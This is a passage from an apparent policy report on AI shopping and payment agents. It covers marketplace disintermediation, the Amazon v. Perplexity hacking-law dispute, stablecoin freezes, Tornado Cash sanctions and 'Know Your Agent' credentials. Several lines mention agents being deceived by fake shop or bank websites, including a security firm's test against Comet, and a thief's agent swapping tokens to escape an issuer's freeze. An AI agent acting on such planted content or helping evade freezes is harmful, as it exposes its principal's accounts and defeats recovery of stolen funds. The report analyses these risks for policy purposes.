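|---|---|---|
| Seller's identity | Intact | The marketplace's duty is gone, though a payment company may identify the seller |
| Recalled goods | Intact, if someone reads the warning | The seller must still obey the ban, but no marketplace removes the listing |
| Age limits | Blinded online, intact at the door | The same, if the seller obeys the law |
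| Payment held until delivery | Intact, where the marketplace offers it | Gone, unless the seller offers it |

### When buyers and sellers meet on a platform and leave it

Freelance marketplaces provide the best evidence on why people give up these protections. Suppose a client finds a designer for a $1,000 job on a site that keeps 10%. If they deal directly, they save $100 between them, but the client has to pay in advance and the site can no longer hold the money. If the client thinks there is a one in five chance that the designer will deliver nothing, the expected loss is $200, so it is cheaper to stay on the site. Leaving becomes cheaper if good ratings lower the client's estimate to one in fifty, because the expected loss is then $20.

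In *Trust and Disintermediation* (2021), Gu and Zhu studied this problem through a randomised trial on an online freelance marketplace. Their registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, *A Randomized Control Trial of User Trust on an Online Two-Sided Marketplace* (2018), describes the design. From February 13 to March 10, 2015, the marketplace changed one feature of its site for a random sample of users and left it unchanged for a control group. The trial involved more than 10,000 people, with at least 5,000 in each group. The feature, which the public entry keeps confidential, increased trust between clients and freelancers.

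The change made clients more likely to hire high-quality freelancers, which should have increased the marketplace's revenue. But where trust became high enough, more clients and freelancers also took their business off the site, and the lost commission offset the gain. The marketplace sold both information about strangers and protection from them, and it earned its commission only if people kept using both. Better information made the protection seem less necessary.

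Because the marketplace chose the two groups at random, the trial is good evidence that trust caused the change. It is weaker evidence of how much business left, because a marketplace cannot see payments made elsewhere. Gu and Zhu instead searched the messages between clients and freelancers for signs that they intended to leave. They also registered the trial three years after it ended and listed only total charges as an outcome, so the registration does not show that they planned from the start to measure off-platform dealing.

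A later study, *Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2021), supports the same explanation by examining what happened when leaving became harder. In October 2017, China suddenly restricted Skype, which freelancers in mainland China had relied on to talk to American clients outside the platform. Gu compared these freelancers with similar ones in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Over the next six months, the amount charged through the platform rose by an estimated 27.5% per job, and hours worked rose by 33.3%. The effect was larger for jobs that needed a lot of discussion and for personal clients, who may care more about saving the fee.

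An algorithm that scored messages for suspicious keywords also detected less intention to leave. That result is less convincing because the algorithm may have counted mentions of Skype, which people had less reason to mention once it stopped working properly. Gu attributes the rise in charges, which doesn't depend on the algorithm, mainly to a change in which freelancers kept working on the platform.

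Estimates of how much business moves off marketplaces vary widely. Christmann and Rösch cite studies that put it at 24% of potential sales for cleaning platforms in Europe, and about 5% for both Russian cleaning services and Airbnb. Gu cites a survey of one large freelance site that put it at about 90% of transactions. The methods and services differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

Clients who leave the site lose the held payment, the dispute process and any insurance the site provides. Freelancers lose protection too, because a client who is supposed to pay them directly might not pay, as Sekar and Siddiq (2026) point out in *Platform Disintermediation*. Other customers are also worse off, since a job done badly outside the site never appears in its ratings.

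Buyers and sellers can be more tempted to leave a marketplace when a purchase is larger, although they also have more to lose. *Platform Leakage*, a study of customers and drivers, found that they were generally more likely to bypass the platform as its quoted price rose, because the saving on commission outweighed the inconvenience of arranging things themselves. An AI agent could remove much of that inconvenience by reading a marketplace's reviews, finding the seller's own website and comparing the two prices in seconds. None of these studies involved AI agents, so how often this will happen is unknown.

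Platforms try to keep customers by hiding contact details until a sale and warning about the risks of dealing elsewhere, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. In Christmann and Rösch's mathematical model, however, a platform can gain when some users leave after a match, because the option to leave attracts people who would otherwise never join. A subscription works better than a commission if customers mainly need help working out what they need. A platform that charged a subscription would have less reason to keep agents out, but customers who left would still lose its protection.

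### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute about shopping agents concerns the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on Amazon's own site while the customer is signed in. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described how it works. The customer's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser then carries them out on Amazon's site, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

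Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. Much of the dispute was about a short label that browsers send to websites to identify themselves. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have shown when an agent was active and let Amazon block it.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the access because its servers directed the Assistant. It relied on a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable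 for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed to the messages.

Perplexity replied that the customer was the one visiting Amazon. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without making Apple a visitor to the shop. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't decide where to click.

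On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit soon suspended the order while it considered an appeal.

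On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The judges considered the Assistant a tool that the customer used to access Amazon. They added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity, which they thought Congress was unlikely to have intended.

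Later that month, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity remained free of the injunction while the lawsuit returned to the lower court.

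The decision concerns only one element of two hacking laws, based on the evidence available early in the case, and gives agents no general right to shop on Amazon. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, or under the same laws if it proves to have more control over the Assistant. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, and it can keep trying to detect and block agents, as Constantin reported it was still doing in November.

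### Anonymous buyers and proof of discrimination

An agent that signs in as the customer gives the marketplace the customer's name and purchase history. An agent could instead open its own account and keep the customer's identity secret. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that this would protect buyers from discrimination but make any remaining discrimination almost impossible to prove.

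Someone who wants a book on a stigmatised subject, for example, could have an agent order it from the agent's own account, pay with a single-use card number or cryptocurrency, and send it to a parcel locker. The shop doesn't learn who the reader is, so it cannot set the price by her neighbourhood or by a guess about her race based on her past purchases. In 2012, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, varied its prices by customers' inferred location and their distance from rival shops.

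If the buyer still suspects discrimination, the same secrecy makes it harder to prove. To prove that a seller intentionally treated her worse, she would usually need to point to a similar customer from another group who was treated better, but the other customers may also be anonymous agents. To prove that a neutral policy hurt one group more than others, she would need to know which customers belonged to that group, and the seller would have no record of this. US courts also dismiss a claim at the outset if the complaint doesn't contain enough facts to make it plausible, and she often could not demand the seller's records to find those facts until she had started a case.

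Mukherjee and Chang note in a footnote that a delivery address, payment data, device characteristics or a link between visits might still identify the buyer. This greatly weakens the argument for most purchases of physical goods. If the agent has the $200 headphones sent to the principal's home, the seller learns the address and can infer a good deal from the neighbourhood. A parcel locker reveals less, but it is probably close to where the buyer lives or works. The argument fits digital goods best, such as a web page that an agent buys with stablecoins from a new wallet.

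An address that lets the seller discriminate may also restore some of the evidence, because an expert could compare what the seller charged in different neighbourhoods. But the seller holds those records, and the buyer may have seen only one price and have no reason to suspect discrimination. Partial anonymity could therefore leave her worse off than either full anonymity or none, because the seller could guess her group but she would have little evidence for a complaint.

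Mukherjee and Chang also assume that shoppers have more legal protection than they do. They take their rules of proof mostly from cases about jobs and housing. The main federal law on race discrimination in ordinary purchases requires proof of intent, so a shopper often could not sue over a neutral policy with unequal effects, even with perfect statistics. Some state laws give shoppers more protection.

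Agents could also help collect evidence. Civil rights groups have long tested landlords by sending pairs of applicants who differ only in race. A group could send a shop hundreds of agents that differ only in delivery address and compare the prices they receive. The results could show a pattern that a court would find plausible, though they would not prove what happened to a particular buyer.

Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthier and more technically skilled people to get anonymous agents first, so discrimination would fall more heavily on customers who could still be identified. They suggest that governments could provide or subsidise such agents. They also treat a shop's refusal to deal with agents as a demand for identification, and compare it with the pass laws that required free Black Americans to carry papers before the Civil War. The comparison is strained, because officials could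 jail people under those laws, while a shopper refused by one website can usually buy elsewhere. It would be stronger if most large shops required identification and shoppers could not buy elsewhere.

### Whether blocking agents protects customers

Amazon says its policy protects customers. It told the court that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, and that security researchers had found risks in Comet. Evidence from outside the case gives the security concern some support, since Guardio's fake Walmart website sometimes deceived Comet. An agent that is deceived by a fake shop might also misuse a customer's Amazon account, which stores a card and address. Amazon also has less information for fraud screening if an agent looks like an ordinary customer.

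The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It considered the possible damage to the shopping experience abstract and reasoned that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant might blame it instead of Amazon. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks and that the expert had been unable to fully reproduce them. The judges were deciding whether Amazon needed urgent protection, so their finding does not establish that shopping agents are safe.

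Critics think platforms are protecting their income. According to Jones Day, Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon earns more than $50 billion a year from advertising, and an agent looking for the cheapest suitable headphones has little reason to click on a sponsored pair. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it also competes with the companies it keeps out. Mukherjee and Chang argue more broadly that a shop dealing with an anonymous agent earns its margin on the sale but loses the chance to build a profile of the buyer, suggest extra products or sell the buyer's data.

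The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the Ninth Circuit to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Someone could agree with them about those laws and still think a marketplace should be free to ban agents in its terms.

A similar dispute over ad blockers shows why a platform's motives are hard to separate. In 2019, Google announced new limits on what Chrome extensions, including ad blockers, could do. It cited security and speed, and the old system did give malicious extensions broad powers. But Google also sells more of the ads that blockers target than any other company. Gamba and colleagues report that developers still disagree about how much blocking ability the change removed. Firefox kept the older system, so users who objected could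 switch browsers. Amazon customers can also go elsewhere, but they may lose Amazon's seller vetting and refunds.

Examining how a ban affects the checks is more useful than guessing at its motive. If Amazon blocks an agent and the customer completes the purchase there without it, the fraud screening works as usual and the customer loses only convenience. If the agent instead buys the same product from the seller's website, the ban has moved the customer to a site with fewer checks. Amazon could partly measure this by tracking what customers do on its own site after it blocks their agents. It could also publish the security standards that an outside agent would have to meet. If it refused agents that met those standards and identified themselves, customer protection would be a much less convincing reason for the ban.

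## Attaching checks to the firms and software still in the path

Suppose an AI agent pays for a counterfeit watch with stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet. No bank or marketplace takes part, but the sale still depends on other firms and software. The seller may need an exchange to turn the tokens into local money. A company issued the tokens, another may have made the wallet app, and somebody wrote the smart contracts. The law could require any of them to provide a check that a bank or marketplace would have made.

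The SEC's rule on order limits worked because no order could reach an exchange without a broker. So the main question for each of the four candidates here is how easily a seller, a thief or an agent could do without it.

### Banks and exchanges that convert money

The best evidence on this approach comes from research on spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) drew on nearly a billion web addresses collected from junk email between August and October 2010. The researchers visited the sites, identified shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software, and made purchases, because a completed card payment reveals which bank collects the money for the shop.

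The researchers obtained bank details for 76 purchases and found that only 13 banks had handled them. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. This figure assumes that all shops in the same sales programme used the same bank, because the researchers did not buy from every site. Their purchases supported the assumption with two exceptions.

The shops could replace their other suppliers cheaply. A new web address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and there were thousands of hosting companies. But a new account for taking card payments took at least five days to get, and often weeks, and a seller that lost its old account could also lose money the processor had held back to cover refunds. Over another four months of the researchers' purchases, several programmes changed banks, but only one bank was new to the researchers.

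Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse to pay blacklisted banks for certain types of goods. A few test purchases could be enough to update the blacklist faster than sellers could open new accounts.

Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit and report it to Visa or MasterCard, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and found that nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

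A programme could keep selling after one of its accounts was closed. McCoy and colleagues checked whether they could still buy from programmes after an account went out of use. They could no longer buy software in 6 of 16 cases that followed a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. For medicines, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints did not make those programmes more likely to fail. Complaints mostly made programmes move to another bank, sometimes at a cost of more than $1 million in withheld funds.

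The numbers are small, but McCoy and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. One software company had pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened, while the complaints about medicines were less thorough. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade in pirated software, and a week later wrote that all the programmes in that trade had closed.

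The surviving sellers adapted. The share of pharmacy payments in the study that carried the wrong business category rose from about 10% in 2010 to about 70% in the study's last two months. One software programme took card payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents from new customers to keep out test buyers, which also drove away real customers. An affiliate of one programme complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed.

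McCoy (2016) described companies that specialised in "bullet-proof" card processing for counterfeit sellers. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that the card networks maintained "a strikingly permissive relationship" with companies accused of fraud. A network earns fees from dishonest shops too, so it needs a legal or commercial reason to give up those fees.

Cryptocurrency makes merchant banks a weaker place to attach checks, because a seller can accept it without one. Some of the software sellers of 2012 tried PayPal and bitcoin without success. Few of their customers used bitcoin, and buying it took effort. An AI agent with a funded wallet removes that obstacle, because its principal doesn't need to know how to pay in stablecoins or even notice that the agent has done so.

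The seller may still need an exchange to obtain local money, but the exchange has less information than a card network because it receives tokens from a wallet, without a shop's name or business category. No single organisation can fine exchanges everywhere in the way Visa could fine its member banks. The seller can also avoid the exchange by paying suppliers in stablecoins or selling the stablecoins to an informal broker, as some people in FATF's case studies did.

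### Companies that issue stablecoins

A stablecoin's smart contract records how many tokens each address holds and updates those balances when tokens are transferred. Many issuers add a deny list, which only they can change. The USDC contract checks the sender and recipient before a transfer and rejects it if either is on the list. It does the same for the signed authorisations that x402 uses.

Suppose a thief's agent holds 50,000 USDC. If Circle adds the agent's address to its blocklist, the agent can still see the tokens and sign payments, but the USDC contract will reject any payment it signs. Circle doesn't need the thief's key or the wallet maker's cooperation to do this.

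Some issuers can also "burn" tokens, which permanently removes them from circulation, and issue the same number to a victim or a government wallet. American courts regularly order them to do this. Without burning and reissuing, the law would have no way to undo a payment on a blockchain.

A freeze works only on tokens the thief still holds. In March 2022, thieves took 25.5 million USDC, along with a much larger amount of ether, from Ronin, a blockchain built for a video game. They soon swapped the USDC for ether, which has no issuer and therefore no deny list. An agent could do this within seconds of a theft. Freezes can also be slow. Tether, which issues USDT, needed two blockchain transactions to complete a freeze, and anyone could see the first. The tracing company AMLBot estimated in 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million out of reach between the two transactions.

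#### The proposal of April 2026

American stablecoin issuers already have to obey sanctions, and they count as money transmitters. The GENIUS Act gives them their own set of duties. The Treasury's FinCEN and its sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), set these out in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). The table shows which duties would extend to transfers that involve the issuer only through its smart contract, such as an agent's payment to a shop.

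| Proposed duty | Dealings with the issuer | Transfers between other people |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out due diligence on customers | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more | Yes | No |
| Be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions | Yes | Yes |
| Obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or burn tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Obey US sanctions | Yes | Yes |

FinCEN believes that most illicit activity with stablecoins takes place in transfers that don't involve the issuer. It decided against requiring issuers to report on these transfers because it thought the burden on them would outweigh the benefit. For an issuer's own dealings, the reporting threshold would rise from the $2,000 that applies to money transmitters. The separate June proposal would not require issuers to identify people who only hold their tokens.

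The requirement to be able to freeze tokens does not specify when issuers must do so. They would not have to decide for themselves whether a transfer broke the law, and FinCEN and OFAC propose no separate duty to monitor other people's transfers. But liability for breaking sanctions is strict. An issuer can face a civil penalty even if it had no reason to know that a sanctioned person was using its tokens, so in practice it has to look for sanctioned people.

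Sidley's *FinCEN, Office of Foreign Assets Control Propose Anti-Money-Laundering Program and Sanctions Requirements* notes that OFAC's regulations have never before required a company to have a sanctions compliance programme. The law firm expects little change in issuers' operations, because OFAC already expected the same elements from companies and took them into account when setting penalties.

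If an agent sends $200 in stablecoins to a fake shop, the proposal will probably not stop the payment, because the shop is not under sanctions and no court has ordered a freeze. If the police later trace the tokens and get a freeze order before the fraudster swaps them, the issuer must comply. The proposal would restore sanctions screening and some chance of recovering stolen money, but not fraud screening or the monitoring that a bank does.

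The public had until June 9 to comment, and the Treasury does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December.

#### Tokens the issuer cannot freeze

An issuer loses most of its control when someone wraps its tokens for use on another blockchain. A service called a bridge locks the original tokens in a contract on the first blockchain and creates the same number of substitutes on the second. The bridge's contract records who holds the substitutes, and the issuer's deny list doesn't apply there because it works only in the issuer's own contract.

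Suppose a bridge has locked 100 million tokens and a thief holds 2 million of the substitutes. The issuer could freeze the bridge's address, but this would also strand the other 98 million, which belong to innocent holders. To stop only the thief, the issuer would need the bridge's operator to act, if the operator has that power. Circle now offers a transfer service that burns USDC on one blockchain and issues new USDC on another, which keeps the tokens under Circle's control, but holders can still use other companies' bridges.

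They can also choose a different stablecoin. FATF describes some that smart contracts issue against deposits of other crypto-assets, sometimes without a central company. Foreign companies issue others, and Sanneh reported that the Treasury's August proposal on exchanges raised new compliance questions about those tokens. If American exchanges could not sell stablecoins that lacked a freezing function, those stablecoins would become less useful to anyone who needs an American exchange, but people who deal only with each other would be less affected.

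### Wallets and websites that connect people to decentralised exchanges

A decentralised exchange is a set of smart contracts that swap one token for another. Most people reach it through a website or wallet app, which shows a price and prepares the instruction to the contract for them to sign. The company behind the app could screen the user's address, ask for identification or warn about a bad price. Some companies do part of this voluntarily. Uniswap Labs, which runs the best-known website of this kind, was blocking 253 addresses by August 2022 because of links to sanctions or crime.

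Japan has considered making such duties compulsory. In late 2025, a working group that advises its financial regulator reviewed the country's crypto laws and discussed decentralised exchanges separately from ordinary ones. A decentralised exchange may have no operator to license, so the group looked at the companies whose apps connect users to it. It discussed duties such as explaining the risks to users and taking steps against money laundering, but left the subject for further study, partly because a strict rule could send users to foreign apps.

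The United States briefly adopted a duty of this kind for taxes. In December 2024, the Internal Revenue Service issued a final rule that would have made the operators of these websites report customers' sales, as stockbrokers do. It expected the rule to cover 650 to 875 businesses and up to 2.6 million taxpayers. Developers objected that they did not hold customers' money or know who their customers were. Congress repealed the rule, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025, before the duty took effect. The repeal also bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

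American law has otherwise mostly left these companies alone. In March 2024, a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claim that Coinbase acted as an unregistered broker by offering a self-hosted wallet. FinCEN's rules also generally exclude companies whose users keep control of their own tokens.

The case for regulating interfaces is weaker for AI agents than for people, because an agent can write an instruction itself and send it to the smart contract without using a website. Many developers will use a wallet company's ready-made software, so a duty on that company would cover their agents. But a criminal could avoid the check by using free software or a copy of the website that leaves it out.

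Interfaces are a better place for checks that users want than for checks they want to avoid, such as an identity check on a thief. Someone whose agent is about to accept a price 30% below the market has no reason to avoid a warning. A duty to warn could therefore protect many people even if it caught almost no criminals, as long as agents pass the warnings on or have instructions to stop.

### Tornado Cash and checks in the code itself

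In August 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that operated as a mixer. A mixer hides the connection between the person who pays tokens in and the person who takes them out. Users deposited a standard amount, such as 10 ether, in a shared pool. They could later withdraw the same amount to a new address with a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that they had made one of the deposits without revealing which one. The larger the pool, the harder it was to match a withdrawal to a deposit.

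OFAC said that Tornado Cash had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen, largely from Ronin. The $7 billion was close to the total that had passed through the service. Elliptic, a tracing company, could link at least $1.5 billion to crime. Some users had ordinary reasons for privacy. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine.

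Nobody could alter the main pools or turn them off, because their developers had given up control in 2020 in a procedure with more than 1,000 volunteers. The sanctions therefore worked through the people and companies around the code. The software site GitHub removed the project's pages, and companies that connect apps to Ethereum blocked requests to the contracts. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. Tether did not freeze USDT there because no law enforcement agency had asked it to. It began freezing sanctioned addresses on its own initiative only in December 2023.

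#### What the sanctions changed

Anders Brownworth and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York measured the effect of the Tornado Cash sanctions in a 2024 staff report, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*. Transaction volume and the variety of users fell immediately after the announcement, and the effect lasted. But the contracts kept working, and some of the activity later returned. Presumably many law-abiding users had left, while people already breaking the law had less reason to. The departures made the pools smaller and mixing less effective, so the sanctions may have hindered even the criminals who stayed.

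The researchers also studied the people and companies that assemble transactions into blocks, the batches in which Ethereum adds them to its ledger. Some refused to include Tornado Cash transactions, and the level of cooperation changed over time. The Tornado Cash transactions that still went through depended on relatively few participants, so the researchers saw the network's resistance to censorship as more fragile than its design suggests.

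Stopping a transaction on Ethereum would require everyone who assembles blocks to refuse it, and partial cooperation only delays it. At a peak in November 2022, nearly 80% of new blocks came through services that screened out sanctioned addresses, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. If 80% of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits for five blocks on average, or about a minute. If 99% exclude it, the average wait is only 20 minutes.

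#### In court

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury with Coinbase's support. In November 2024, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. OFAC had relied on a law that lets it block the "property" of foreign persons. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that a contract can't be owned if nobody can change it or keep others from using it. They added that updating the law for such technology was Congress's job.

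The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can alter, so OFAC can still act against code that someone controls and against people who use a mixer to evade sanctions. In March 2025, the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list.

Criminal cases against the developers continued. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In the United States, prosecutors charged another developer, Roman Storm, in 2023. They argued that he and his colleagues ran the website, profited from the service and could have added effective controls. In April 2022, the developers had begun screening out sanctioned addresses on the website, but the screen did not affect the underlying contracts, and a user could avoid it by first moving the tokens to a new address.

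In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to break sanctions. Storm asked the judge to set the conviction aside, and prosecutors remained free to retry him on the undecided charges. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without bad intent was not a crime, and that the department would not bring new charges like the one Storm was convicted of when the software is truly decentralised and its developers never control users' money.

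The prosecutions may deter future developers more than the sanctions on the contracts did, because developers can go to prison. But prosecution can't add a check to deployed code that nobody can change, and it may also deter people who write privacy software for lawful users.

A developer can instead include a check before releasing the code. Buterin and four co-authors proposed this for mixers in 2023. In their design, called privacy pools, a user proves that their deposit belongs to a group that excludes deposits from known thefts, without revealing which deposit it is. An exchange could accept tokens that come with this proof and question the rest. Someone still has to decide which deposits to exclude. A thief can also use a mixer without the check, so the design would mainly help honest users show they are not thieves.

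### How the four compare

| Where the law puts the check | What it covers | Main cost | Typical error | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and exchanges | Money that someone converts | Staff and software at every firm | Refusing a lawful business that looks risky | Spending the tokens or using an informal broker |
| Stablecoin issuers | Every transfer in the issuer's own contract | Tracing addresses and handling orders | Freezing an innocent person or a shared address | Swapping or wrapping the tokens |
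| Wallets and websites | People and agents that use that company's software | Compliance by many small developers | Blocking someone who received tainted tokens | Sending instructions straight to the contract |
| Code | Every user of that code | Mistakes that may be impossible to correct | Treating all users as criminals, or letting a fault affect them all | Using a copy without the check |

Token issuers have the widest reach at the lowest cost, because one entry on a deny list applies to every wallet, exchange and agent that uses the token. This makes them the best firms to enforce sanctions and court orders to recover stolen money. They are poorly suited to screening for fraud, because they know little about what a payment is for, and to running suitability tests, because they know nothing about the investor.

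Banks and exchanges know their customers, so they are still the best place to monitor for laundered money. The spam studies suggest that this works when a few firms control something sellers cannot easily replace and when pressure on those firms is persistent. It will work less well as more people spend stablecoins without converting them.

Checks at different points can support one another. A thief who fears a freeze will swap USDC for ether, but may then need an exchange to obtain dollars, and the exchange can see on the public ledger where the ether came from. Each extra step adds fees and delays for the thief. But each extra check can also harm honest people, because tracing companies' lists contain mistakes and several firms may rely on the same list.

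Such errors spread in the days after the Tornado Cash sanctions. Someone sent small amounts of ether from the mixer to the public addresses of celebrities and crypto executives, who had no way to refuse it. Automatic screening tools then linked these people to a sanctioned service, and the website of Aave, a lending service, temporarily blocked some of them. OFAC later said it would not prioritize enforcement against people who had received these unwanted payments. Someone could contaminate an agent's wallet just as easily, and if no person was watching it, its payments might fail for days before anyone found out why.

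### The power to freeze and how to limit it

A company that can stop a thief's payment can also stop a dissident's, and governments or campaigners may press it to do so. In December 2010, Visa, MasterCard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables, although no court had ordered them to. Boise State Public Radio (2013) reported that publishers of controversial erotic literature and feminist pornography could no longer take card payments. Campaigners also wanted the card networks to cut off "mail order bride" businesses.

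Courts have sometimes stopped officials from pressing payment firms to drop a customer. In 2015, an Illinois sheriff wrote to Visa and MasterCard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried adverts for sex work, and both did so within days. A federal appeals court ordered him to stop, because an official may not use threats to make a private company suppress speech that he could not lawfully suppress himself. Backpage could sue because it knew who had applied the pressure. A business told only that it breached a firm's terms may never learn that an official was involved.

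Stablecoins make the problem more serious in some respects. A person who loses a card account can often find another bank, but an issuer that burns someone's tokens destroys the money itself. Most holders have no account with the issuer, so it may not know whom to notify and may have no procedure for hearing their complaints. The power to freeze tokens is also a security risk, since a criminal who stole the issuer's keys could freeze other people's tokens.

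Supporters of freezing can point to the money it helps victims recover. In June 2025, the Justice Department filed a claim to more than $225 million in stablecoins that it linked to investment scams. If no issuer had been able to freeze the tokens, the department might have been able to do little to stop their holders from moving them. Tokens that no issuer could freeze would protect scammers just as much as they would protect dissidents.

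The GENIUS Act defines a lawful order as one that identifies the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and is open to judicial or administrative review or appeal. This excludes a vague request to cut off a type of business. FinCEN's April proposal would have issuers assess risk customer by customer, partly to protect them from pressure to close accounts for political reasons, according to Sidley. But these assessments cover only the issuer's own customers. Neither safeguard stops an issuer from freezing tokens on its own initiative if its terms allow it.

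Sanctions also take effect without a judge's prior approval. A sanctioned person can ask OFAC to remove them from the list or sue, but either takes time. The Tornado Cash users waited more than two years for their appeal ruling, even with a large company's backing.

In 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 20 other organisations asked PayPal and its subsidiary Venmo to publish figures on account closures, tell customers why they had lost access and offer a prompt appeal. An issuer could do the same for frozen addresses. It could post the reason and its contact details publicly, so that the holder or their agent could find them even if the issuer doesn't know who the holder is.

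Requiring a court order before every freeze would protect holders most, but a thief's agent could swap the tokens before a judge read the application. It would be better to let an issuer freeze tokens immediately on specific evidence of theft, but require it to release them after a few days unless a court extended the freeze. The issuer would need a court order to burn them. A mistaken freeze would still hurt someone who needed the money that week, so the issuer should have to compensate holders when it acts carelessly.

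## Attaching checks to the agent and whoever runs it

In a speech on November 16, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said large banks had reported software agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). The banks could not always verify who an agent was, whether the customer had authorised it or whether it was doing what the customer had asked. A stablecoin issuer's ability to freeze stolen tokens does not help banks make these checks.

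The law could try to close this gap by attaching checks to the agent, to a legal entity that the agent belongs to, or to the company that supplies it.

### What a bank or shop needs to know

Payment companies call checks on the agent itself Know Your Agent, after "know your customer". Gong divides them into five parts.

| Part | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which person or company stands behind it? | A lasting identifier, with a record of the operator and principal |
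| Capability | What is the agent technically able to do? | Its model or software version, its tools and its test results |
| Authority | What may it do for this principal? | A mandate, spending limits, approved recipients and a way to withdraw permission |
| Provenance | What led to this particular action? | The instruction, the data it used and the steps it took |
| Recourse | Who can stop the action, dispute it or put it right? | A responsible human, a pause control, and a dispute procedure or insurance |

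Gong stresses that being able to do something doesn't give an agent the authority to do it. An agent that has a customer's bank password can move all her money, even if she only asked it to find a better savings rate.

Provenance matters when an agent has authority but has been misled. Even if the customer allowed transfers, a fake bank's website might trick the agent into making one. The payment would be within the agent's limits, and only a record of what the agent read would reveal the cause.

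A bank would also have to repeat these checks. Unlike a customer's date of birth, an agent's model can change overnight if the operator switches it, and the old test results may then no longer apply.

An independent party also has to verify the evidence. Gong cites research that found many entries in a public blockchain registry of AI agents were placeholders with no active agent. A bank has little reason to trust an agent just because it is listed in a registry that accepts unverified entries.

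### A signed credential, step by step

The most detailed design for such evidence comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes a credential that a company's officer would issue to an agent. For example, a company might want an agent to exchange its spare dollars for euros, up to $50,000 at a time, until the end of March.

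1. An accredited issuer verifies the company and gives it a digital credential containing its identity code.
2. The finance director holds a second credential, which proves who she is and what position she has in the company.
3. She signs a mandate for the agent. It lists the permitted actions, the limit on each transaction, the approved recipients and the dates. It also links the agent's signing key to her own credential.
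4. The agent sends its instruction to the payment firm, along with the mandate and the two credentials behind it.
5. The payment firm verifies each signature back to the company, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate and compares the instruction with the limits.
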